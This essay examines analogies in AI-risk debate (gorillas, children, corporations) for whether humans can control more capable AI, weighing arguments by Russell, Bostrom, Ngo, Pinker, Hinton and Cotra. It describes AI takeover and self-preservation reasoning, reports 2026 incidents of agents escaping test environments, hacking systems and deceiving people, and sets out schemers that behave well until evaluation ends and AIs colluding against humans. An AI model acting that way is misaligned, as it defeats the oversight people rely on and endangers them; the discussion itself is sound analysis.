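# Gorillas, children and corporations: can the less capable control the more capable?

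## What the gorilla comparison claims, and how to test an analogy

A central question in the study of AI risk is whether humans could keep control of an AI more capable than themselves. The question is hardest for superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People have no experience of living with such a system, so they often argue from relations they know, such as those between humans and apes, parents and children, or citizens and the corporations or states around them. The best known of these comparisons is with apes, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell named it the gorilla problem. The argument is that humans dominate gorillas because humans are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans might come to dominate humans.

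One party controls another if it can decide what the other does, and can correct or stop it when it does otherwise. It influences the other if it can change what the other does without having the final say. A driving lesson shows the difference. A friend in the passenger seat can tell a learner to slow down, and a sensible learner will usually listen, but the learner decides. A professional instructor has a second brake pedal and can stop the car whatever the learner thinks. This works even if the instructor isn't the better driver. But a learner who wanted to keep going and knew how to disconnect the pedal would leave the instructor with only influence.

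Writers on AI do not always distinguish control from influence. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), describes the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". He later spoke of a "loss-of-control transition" after which people "no longer have a say in what happens", as Nathan Gardels reported in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026). Absolute power is the fullest form of control, while having no say at all means losing influence as well. Many arrangements lie between these extremes, in which people could still affect what machines do but could not overrule them. Even gorillas have a little influence over humans, since a charging silverback makes a tourist back away.

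### From Turing to the gorilla problem

In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said he expected that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The remark includes little argument and does not mention animals. In the 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell filled in the reasoning he thought lay behind it. Human power over the world comes from intelligence, so more intelligent machines would have more power, and people would then have to keep power over them forever. Russell said that, put that way, people obviously could not. The comparison with other species supports the first step, because humanity's position among the animals is the main evidence that intelligence brings power.

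The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable about sparrows. Tired after long days of building nests, they imagine how easy life would be with an owl to look after the old and the young and watch for the cat. They decide to find an owl egg or an abandoned chick. One sparrow objects that they should learn to tame an owl before bringing one home. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait. A few stay behind to work on taming anyway, but soon find this difficult with no owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

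The sparrows are better placed than any ape, since they choose whether to raise the owl and have time to prepare. Their mistake is to do things in the wrong order. Bostrom makes a bleaker comparison in his preface where, according to Rupert Cocke's *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (2026), he observed that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

In 2015 Bostrom responded to the common reassurance that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. The research group AI Impacts, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), quotes his reply: "why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity"? Bostrom said humans do have an off switch, and mimed choking to show it. On his account, chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to use it but failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent machine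 would be much better at that. A switch therefore gives control only while its target is unable or unwilling to guard against it. Turing had not supplied a mechanism, as Bostrom did by pointing to anticipation and planning.

The example is weaker than it looks in one respect, because chimpanzees cannot form a plan for humans to foil, whereas people have been discussing how to switch off AI for decades. Neanderthals would be a closer case, but nobody knows how much human cunning contributed to their disappearance.

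Russell named the comparison in 2019. Around ten million years ago, he says, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the genetic lineage that led to humans, and gorillas would not be pleased with the result. Matthew Butterick's essay on AI risk, *Domination*, quotes him as saying that they have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem for people, in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Supremacy and autonomy are different, since a small country beside a large one has no supremacy but may still run most of its own affairs.

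Russell has continued to use the comparison. It was a theme of his December 2025 appearance on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, in the episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). In January 2026 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that if people create systems more powerful than themselves, without being able to control them or guarantee that they behave safely, they will lose any say over their own existence, like chimpanzees in relation to humans. This conditional claim describes what failure would be like but gives no separate reason to expect it. A month later he sounded less conditional. The broadcaster NDTV (2026) reported that he cited Turing's line about feeble powers and said that "we seem to be in the process, today, of losing control".

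Gardels connects Russell's warnings with an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. This was a single failure of control, and it takes further argument to conclude from it that humans could end up permanently in the gorillas' position.

### The second-species argument

The fullest attempt at that argument comes from Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Ngo warned that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, and called this the second-species argument. In Ngo's version, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

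1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans. *(Capability)*
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. *(Goals)*
3. Those goals will be misaligned with human ones: they will aim at outcomes that people do not want, and pursuing them will come at the expense of what people do want. *(Goals)*
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future. *(Capability, measured against whatever precautions people take)*

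Ngo expects the second premise to hold because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour and some of the resulting goals will grow in scope. The case for the third is that human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Whether the fourth holds depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well people cooperate politically.

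Since the conclusion depends on all four premises, doubt about any of them lowers confidence in it. A reader who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. Those numbers are only an illustration. Ngo gives no figures, but is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. Ngo therefore trusts both premises about capability more than either premise about goals.

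AI Impacts sets out a simpler version. Humans dominate other animals, even driving some extinct, mainly because they have superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control over the future, and the future will lose most of its value. AI will be that species. Every step concerns capability rather than what the AI would want, although the loss of most of the future's value plainly depends on what it would want.

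When there is room for only a couple of sentences, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary ("Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans"). Carlsmith likes this version as a prompt to intuition but admits that it is "very far from airtight logic".

The short versions can omit the premises about goals because anyone who thinks of gorillas fills them in without noticing. Humans wanted land that other animals lived on, and took it. Ngo says explicitly that human success took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. Whether a machine would have such a drive is a separate question, and the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that being intelligent does not entail wanting to dominate. Ngo concedes that the premises about goals may rely too much on treating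 AIs as if they were people, but sees no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so.

The people who make these comparisons also point out that gorillas did not design humans, whereas people design AI. Carlsmith, comparing AI with the arrival of aliens, notes that "we get to build the aliens in question", and Russell wrote in 2019 that people have some say over AI, as they would not over aliens. Russell's proposed remedy depends on this difference. He would have developers build machines that are uncertain what humans want, and that therefore defer to people and accept being switched off. Such machines could be as capable as anyone likes, so the remedy changes the third premise but not the first. Russell, at least, therefore does not think that the gorillas' fate follows from a gap in intelligence alone.

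### What makes an analogy strong

An argument by analogy has four parts. The source case is the familiar one, here humans and gorillas. The target case is the unknown one, here AI and humans. The shared feature is that one side is more intelligent than the other. The inferred feature, which the arguer carries over from the source to the target, is that the more intelligent side ends up in control.

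An argument from analogy is strong only if the shared feature causes the inferred one. Suppose a drug poisons rats because an enzyme breaks it down into something toxic. If people break the drug down with the same enzyme, a doctor has good reason to worry that it will poison them too. The fact that rats and people both have four limbs gives no such reason. The strength of the argument depends on whether the similarities include the cause, not on how many there are.

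AI Impacts lists several reasons to doubt that greater intelligence causes control. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. This example is weak, since elephants and moths hardly compete for anything, but it does show that a gap in intelligence is not enough by itself. A calculator beats every human at sums but has no power over anyone, so "cognitive abilities" is too broad unless we specify which abilities bring power. Human dominance may also owe less to individual brains than to culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on.

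Mike Brock makes the second of these points in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026). When a podcast guest asks listeners to imagine being the animal, Brock wants the host to ask which of the animal's properties the guest is attributing to the software, and how anyone established that the software has them. He objects that the guest moves from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", without arguing for either step. This objection is fair to the podcast version and to Carlsmith's two lines, but less fair to Ngo, who spells out the steps and defends each. Butterick challenges the link differently, arguing that if something can dominate people by other means, its intelligence relative to theirs is irrelevant. For example, an AI of ordinary intelligence could dominate people by working as a ruthless propagandist.

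All this comes down to three questions that anyone can put to a comparison of this kind:

1. What gives one side its hold over the other in the source case?
2. Would the same thing operate between people and AI?
3. Which contrary cases did the arguer leave out?

The third is included because one vivid case usually fits several explanations, and we can tell them apart only by looking at other cases. In some of those cases, the less capable seem to control the more capable, unlike with the gorillas. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton often mentions the control a baby has over its mother, and corporations have far more skill than any single citizen yet mostly obey the law.

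### The charge of selective choice

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett criticised analogies about AI in general, mainly because they leave out other comparable cases. He distinguishes three uses of an analogy: to explain an unfamiliar concept, to put a picture in the listener's head, or to serve as one member of a reference class, a set of similar cases used to work out how often something happens. The first two uses can be good explanation, but they prove nothing. The third can count as evidence, though the evidence is weak until somebody does the work rigorously. Barnett thinks speakers constantly go from offering a picture to treating it as proof, and listeners come away believing they have heard a specific and credible model of AI when nobody has one.

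The charge that analogies are chosen selectively rests on two examples. In the first, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but may still tear its owner's face off when it grows up. Barnett asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. A plausible answer is that a retriever would not have supported the warning. The second example is human evolution, which people who expect AIs to end up with unintended goals often cite because natural selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures who care about much else. They could as easily have cited the way a person learns within one lifetime.

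Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee and evolution analogies both show that misaligned AI is logically possible. To show that it is likely, someone would have to search the whole reference class for relevant cases, regardless of the image each one evokes, and see how often things went wrong. Barnett thinks it would be better still to mostly drop the analogies and argue about AI directly.

Applying the three questions changes how the choice of animal looks. Retrievers are safe company largely because people bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years, which they did not do with chimpanzees. AI developers also keep the models that behave well, and this supports the retriever comparison unless a model learns to behave well only while someone is testing it. But humans are more intelligent than both animals, so neither is much evidence about whether the less capable can control the more capable.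 A fair count of cases for that question would exclude both.

Barnett's readers gave several answers. One was that there is no alternative to analogy, because the systems at issue do not exist yet and no one has a theory of how they will think, so nobody can supply detailed models. Another concerned Barnett's own picture of the future, in which AIs fill roles made for humans, learn from human data, and improve step by step while people inspect and select them. Barnett called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Readers replied that extrapolation is also a form of comparison, since someone has to decide which part of the past the future will resemble and whether change will stay smooth, and that this reasoning is left unstated. Barnett had said the picture was an illustration, which weakens the objection a little, but it still needs evidence as much as the chimpanzee analogy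 does. Barnett expected human engineering to determine directly how AIs behave, but by 2026, according to NDTV, Russell was describing systems that their own creators do not understand.

A more practical suggestion than Barnett's full search was to pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain why the analogy fits better. People haven't agreed on the boundaries of the class of "less capable parties facing more capable ones", so a count would mostly reflect where the counter had drawn the line.

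People can also select precedents by ruling some out. A critic writing in 2026 complained that people who expect disaster dismiss each reassuring precedent on the ground that AI is different. If someone points out that rulers have held coerced populations down for millennia, they reply that slaves had human goals and limited power, and that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If the precedent is that humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly maximise anything, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find something to maximise. No firm has sacked its programmers to spend the money on computing power, which suggests that AI is not yet speeding up its own development, but they reply that a system one step more advanced would get round whatever is holding it back. The critic objects that no observation could ever count against people who argue like this,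 because they specify the future system so loosely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way they need. The critic thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent.

The defence is that some differences are real. The history of electricity or television is a poor guide to whether AI will take over all human mental work, because AI has a clear mechanism for doing so and those technologies had none. This seems right, but anyone appealing to a difference has to name it and connect it to the cause. For example, someone could argue that slaves could not copy themselves in an afternoon and that masters relied on this, which would be a reason to set the precedent of slavery aside. Saying only that AI is unlike anything before it would rule out the gorilla comparison too.

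## Apes: where human power comes from, and whether machines would seek it

We can learn little about AI from the gorilla problem unless machines have, or could acquire, the abilities that gave humans their power. Even then, a machine that could take power might have no reason to try, so we need separate evidence about its motives.

### Which abilities bring power

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, rather than a single scale running from small animals up to geniuses. Each species is strong in some kinds and weak in others. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly expects AIs to be similarly uneven, with no single machine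 better than people at everything.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it, so one side evidently does not have to be better at everything to dominate the other.

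The evidence on chimpanzee memory is weaker than Russell's remark suggests. The best-known experiment is in Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for as little as 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, and then white squares covered them. The subject had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79 per cent of trials right at 210 milliseconds, about the same as at 650. Nine university students got worse as the time shrank, and none came near Ayumu's score. But Ayumu's mother Ai, the other chimpanzee in the comparison, scored below the human average.

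The chimpanzees had also practised for a long time, while each student had only one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people practised the task and both matched Ayumu. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with about seven for human adults. That puts chimpanzees roughly level with a child of four or five.

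Russell's argument still holds without his example, because any ability in which another animal beats people would do, and Kelly had already given one, the squirrel's memory. The exchange doesn't settle which abilities give power over others, though a squirrel's memory and a calculator's arithmetic do not.

Among other animals, general cleverness does not seem to bring dominance. The elephants and moths that AI Impacts mentions hardly compete, but leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, and the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees do not reshape their surroundings to prevent it. The writer, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest. Ravens also dominate very little, though *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that they do about as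 well as apes on tests of both kinds. If humans are the only species whose intelligence brought general dominance, something more specific than intelligence probably explains it.

### Culture and the collective brain

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits human dominance to "collective brains", groups of people who learn from one another over generations, rather than to innate intelligence. These groups produce cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. The interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025) includes two examples. Marooned European explorers, who lacked local knowledge, regularly starved in places where foragers had thrived for thousands of years. And some peoples process cassava in about ten steps that remove its cyanide, a procedure that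 no individual would be likely to work out alone.

The timing also fits the cultural explanation. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For most of that time, people had brains much like ours but far less power. Brains still matter, since chimpanzees have had just as long and have built nothing comparable. The cultural explanation therefore needs some difference between individual humans and individual apes that lets culture accumulate only in humans.

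In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues looked for that difference in children too young for school. They gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes. In one, the subject had to track a hidden reward as it changed place. The social tasks dealt with communication, learning by watching, and working out what another person was looking at or trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of trials each group got right, with the overall scores above those for two of the sixteen individual tasks.

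| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |

The children and chimpanzees scored the same on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. The gap was widest when the subject had to learn a solution by watching someone else, which is the skill cumulative culture most obviously depends on. The chimpanzees were far better at the stick task, though each subject had only one try.

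Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctive human ability might instead be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, since the children also beat the apes on three of the four tasks about causes. Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were two and a half. Human reasoning about the physical world keeps developing long after that age, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the later growth comes from teaching. The experiment supports the claim that humans start with an advantage in learning from others, but it doesn't establish that adult humans and adult apes are otherwise equal.

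### Whether the step could happen again

Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), uses the cultural explanation to argue against the comparison with AI. On this account, humans differ from chimpanzees because they acquired symbolic language and cumulative technology, having previously had neither. Vinding calls these zero-to-one steps and argues that they can happen only once. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could only refine the predictions, which is a much smaller change than going from no physics to physics. Humans also already harvest energy and build libraries, so later minds could only harvest more and build larger ones.

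Vinding therefore concludes that people would not be as baffled by a superior AI as chimpanzees are by people. Physics, economics and game theory apply to any mind with limited resources, and humans already know all three. Gorillas have no such understanding of humans. But understanding an opponent in general terms may not help much in a contest. Anyone can learn the rules of Go in an afternoon, but that isn't enough to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program. Russell compares switching off a superintelligent machine to trying to beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

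Vinding also uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide compared with what lies above it. On the standard Elo scale, an early beginner rates about 300 and the best human rating ever is 2882, while estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. The champion is much closer to perfect play than to the beginner. Yet with a gap of 700 points, the champion would win only about 1.5 per cent of games against the machine, even though it has no ability that the champion lacks altogether.

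Vinding's argument has a serious weakness as reassurance about control. A zero-to-one step may explain how humans came to dominate apes, but smaller gaps have been enough for domination elsewhere. Technologically advanced societies have enslaved or destroyed less advanced ones, even though both sides had language and inherited technology. Vinding mainly argues against the idea that one AI could suddenly leap ahead of the whole world by improving its own "brain", and does not offer the essay as a case for complacency. The history of human culture does count against such a leap, because human power grew across many minds and over a long time.

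### Machines that inherit human culture

Cumulative culture may also be easier for a machine to acquire than for an ape. Chimpanzees can't read, while a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People who replied to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* added that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train and eventually dies, but software can copy itself in minutes and doesn't have to lose what it has learned. If power comes from collective brains, a large group of AIs that share their results could form one too.

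One commenter on the post gave Vinding's answer, that a species either accumulates culture or does not, so AI could differ from humans only in speed. Another imagined waking for one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual, and expected to be overwhelmed by the changes after a few such days. A difference in speed could be enough to overwhelm humans if much of the world ran at the faster pace. A third commenter pointed out that current systems depend heavily on inherited knowledge, and that a modern language model built in 1950, with no internet to learn from, might not have been able to do much.

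Copying would also make such a group quick to assemble, since nobody would have to raise or school its members. A company that ran 10,000 copies of one system for four days would get about 110 years of continuous work. If the copies could also build on one another's results, it would be hard to argue that cumulative culture will remain a human advantage.

Thinking alone would not give such a group power over people, though. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone drives progress "thinkism", and points out that nobody can learn how cells age without experiments. Humans displaced gorillas with farms, roads and weapons, not by thought alone. For now, AIs can use such things only where people build them and hand them over.

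### The drive to dominate

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker sees no reason why a highly intelligent machine would want to rule anyone. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans it came from natural selection, which favoured those who beat their rivals and amassed resources. Human reasoning therefore comes with a desire to dominate, but Pinker thinks it is a mistake to assume that intelligence in general does.

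The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence, like horns, is useful to an animal that already has a drive to dominate but does not create that drive. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun infer that the drive has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They suggest that if humans had descended from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation.

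This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition. However, the elephants are evidence about dominance within a species, which isn't what harmed the gorillas. Farmers clear forests because they want the land, not because they want to rule the gorillas there. Humans with no urge to dominate would still have been a disaster for gorillas if they had wanted to grow crops.

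Zador and LeCun also rely on the fact that AI did not go through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that it will. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI systems in a competitive market will meet all three conditions, and that we should expect selfish AIs because selection usually produces selfish creatures.

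The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by keeping aggressive animals from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. When humans decide which animals breed, the population is domesticated, and selection can favour whatever the humans want. AI is domesticated in this sense, since developers decide which systems to build, copy and release. On this view, the golden retriever would be a better model for AI than any wild animal.

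Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated does not mean safe. Some breeders deliberately bred vicious dogs, and an army that selected AIs for lethality would get lethal AIs. Domestication can also end. Animals go feral when they escape and choose their own mates, and AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs competing in this way could gravely endanger human societies.

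A system might understand how its developers were selecting and behave well only to be selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. This works as a reply to Hendrycks. But a system with aims of any kind might hide them because its developers would change them if they knew, and it would then fail to achieve them. Russell relies on this argument, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave out of their paper.

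### Russell's reply: subgoals

Russell agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not supply goals. He writes that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. They disagree about what follows once a machine has a goal. Russell argues that a capable machine will seek whatever helps with almost any goal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, as instrumental subgoals, even if no one gave it a survival instinct. It would avoid being switched off because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

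Pinker rejects the fear that a machine would pursue its goal regardless of the side effects. He finds it absurd that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the world without testing it, or that a machine so brilliant would make elementary blunders about what they meant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has raised a similar objection to the idea of such blunders. Russell replies that the machine need not misunderstand anything. It may know that its plan harms people, but if its objective does not include their welfare, knowing this will not change what it does. Humans similarly understand that logging harms gorillas and often log anyway.

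Russell's argument shows that survival and resources are useful for most goals, but not that every machine will pursue them. A chess program would lose its game if someone unplugged the computer, but it has no concept of computers or plugs, so it does nothing to prevent this. A system will pursue survival and resources only if it understands its own situation, plans ahead, and prioritizes its objective over the limits that people set. Russell says explicitly that he is describing machines with a fixed objective, which he wants developers to stop building. Whether machines would seek power therefore depends largely on how real systems behave when a limit prevents them from completing their task.

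### Agents that left their test environments

Some evidence on this came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that some of their leading models had escaped from closed test environments and hacked into other systems, Egan (2026) reported for CNN in *Godfather of AI*. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its agents had hacked another organisation. The same week, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people, without anyone prompting it to.

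Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, told CNN that the OpenAI and Anthropic models were amoral, not evil: "They're just trying to complete their goals." If he is right, the agents crossed the limits while doing tasks that people had given them, and nothing in Egan's account suggests that any of them wished to rule. This fits Pinker's view of machine psychology fairly well. But his reassurance that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab is less convincing now, because agents have since broken out of the environments their developers built to contain them.

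The incidents fit Russell's account better, but they support only part of it. An agent that breaks out to finish its work is treating a restriction as an obstacle, much as Russell would predict. Evidence that agents resist being switched off or gather resources for later use would support his account more directly, but Egan reports neither. Hinton, whom Egan interviewed, expects systems to get better at escaping control as they get smarter.

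By Boudry and Friederich's standard, these agents were still domesticated as long as the companies kept deciding which models to copy and release. But an agent that can break into outside computers already has one of the skills it would need to copy itself onto them. If it did so to finish a task, it would become feral even though no one had bred it for ambition.

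## Parents and children: control that rests on care

A capable machine might treat the limits people set as obstacles, and one remedy is to make it care about those people. The usual model for this is a parent. Hinton has used comparisons with children both to suggest how such control could work and to show how hard it could be. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that there is only one model of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he compared a human supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the gap could be much greater.

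Hinton had not changed his mind, since in the 2025 talk he also warned that AI might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The two comparisons are compatible because a baby's safety depends on what its mother wants, whereas the five-year-old's supervision fails because it depends on what a child can notice and understand. Hinton thinks human judgment will not be enough to control a superintelligence, so its motives will have to be good.

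### How a baby steers a parent

A baby affects its mother through signals, even though it cannot threaten her, pay her or understand what she is doing. The signals work because evolution gave her a strong response to them. Hinton's explanation, in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, is that a mother "can't bear the sound of the baby crying", that hormones affect her, and that she finds being nice to the baby rewarding.

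A baby's looks are also a signal. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain infant features, which he called the baby schema, trigger care in adults. They include a large head, a high forehead, big eyes, chubby cheeks and a small nose and mouth. Lorenz observed animals and people but took no measurements, according to the review *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, so later researchers had to test the idea.

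In 2009, Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of real infants, changing the width of the face, the length of the forehead and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth to make some versions more babyish than the original and others less. Then 122 undergraduates rated how cute each infant was and how much they wanted to take care of it. The more babyish versions scored higher on both questions than either the originals or the less babyish versions. Because the researchers changed only these features, they could be fairly sure that the features made the difference. However, saying you want to take care of an infant is much easier than doing it, and the students only had to give ratings.

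The response also extends beyond human babies. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues, 2014) found that similar changes to pictures of people, dogs and cats affected how cute the faces seemed, even to children aged three to six. An AI company could therefore give its product some of a baby's influence over users by designing it with a round face and large eyes.

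Signals only affect an animal that is disposed to respond to them. In rats and sheep, damage to certain brain regions makes mothers lose interest in their young, according to Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, even though a lamb can still bleat as loudly as before. A baby's control over its mother therefore depends almost entirely on the mother, which is why Hinton wants to change the AI rather than the humans.

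### Where parental care stops

Even a healthy mother does not give her young everything they want. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose another week of milk benefits a baby by B, but harms the mother's later offspring by C because it delays her next pregnancy. A mother is equally related to all her offspring, so natural selection favours mothers who stop once C is greater than B. The baby is twice as closely related to itself as to a full brother or sister, so selection favours babies who try to keep the milk coming until C is greater than 2B.

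If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 4, for example, the mother does better to stop, but the baby counts the cost as only 2 and does better to continue. Trivers noted that the young cannot win such a conflict by force, so they use signals and may act hungrier or more helpless than they are. Selection then favours parents who can detect the exaggeration.

AIs have no equivalent of genetic relatedness to settle how much they should give up for people, so developers would have to decide that and then get the AIs to comply. In August 2026, Hinton said developers must make AIs care about people "more than they care about themselves", as Egan reported. That is more care than evolution reliably produced in mothers, whose care for one child competes with their other chances to reproduce.

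Hinton's word "controlled" is also too strong for what a baby does. When a hungry baby cries at night, its mother gets up and feeds it. A few years later the same child refuses a vaccination, perhaps crying much louder, and she holds the child's arm still for the nurse. In both cases she acts on her own view of what the child needs. The child can influence her, but if it controlled her, it could have stopped the injection. When a mother checks her sleeping baby's temperature, she is looking after it without the baby doing anything to influence her.

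The best defence of Hinton's word "control" is that a mother who cannot bear her baby's crying is not free to ignore it. This gets her attention, but she still chooses how to respond. If she only wanted to stop hearing the crying, she could wear earplugs. She feeds the baby because she cares about it. Similarly, an AI trained only to reduce human complaints might stop people from complaining if that were easier than fixing the problems.

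Hinton seems to accept that under his proposal people would no longer have the final say over AI. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) quotes him explaining that you can fire an assistant but "you can’t fire your mother". People who could not dismiss an AI would no longer control it, however kindly it treated them.

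Children also grow up and learn to look after themselves, and many eventually make decisions for their ageing parents. Humans in the care of a superintelligent mother might never reach that stage, because she would remain more capable than they are.

The comparison can also be reversed, since people make AI and could be thought of as its parents. It then implies that the child, AI, will take over. Hinton has called AI a "cute tiger cub" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*), which is much the same warning as the lion-cub comparison. Human parents can usually accept their loss of power because they have had about twenty years to get to know the child, who shares their human nature, whereas AI developers have less basis for trusting their systems.

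### The heir who must hire a guardian

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) illustrates how hard it could be to judge a more capable party's motives. It imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make a parent's decisions, such as where the child lives and goes to school. With no CVs or references, the child has to rely on interviews and trials.

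Some applicants are saints, who sincerely want to help. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. Cotra considers three tests the child might set, and the wrong people can pass all of them.

| Test | How a sycophant passes | How a schemer passes |
|---|---|---|
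| Explain your plans | Offers a bad plan that sounds good to a child | Says whatever will get the job |
| Make the decisions I would make | Decides as an eight-year-old would, which would sink the company | Copies the child until hired |
| Run everything for a trial period | Keeps the child happy whatever the later cost | Behaves well until the trial ends |

The child stands for the people training an AI, and the tests stand for the training, which rewards a system for how its behaviour looks. A saint would pass too, but the child cannot tell a saint from the other applicants who pass. The money may be gone by the time the child is old enough to realise the mistake.

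Developers have some advantages over the heir. They can test a system in thousands of staged situations and try to examine its internal workings, though Cotra described these in 2021 as largely inscrutable. They could also reward one AI for reporting another's misconduct, so that sycophants would help expose schemers. Pessimists reply that if most of the systems are schemers, they will do better by cooperating with one another once they are collectively stronger than humans.

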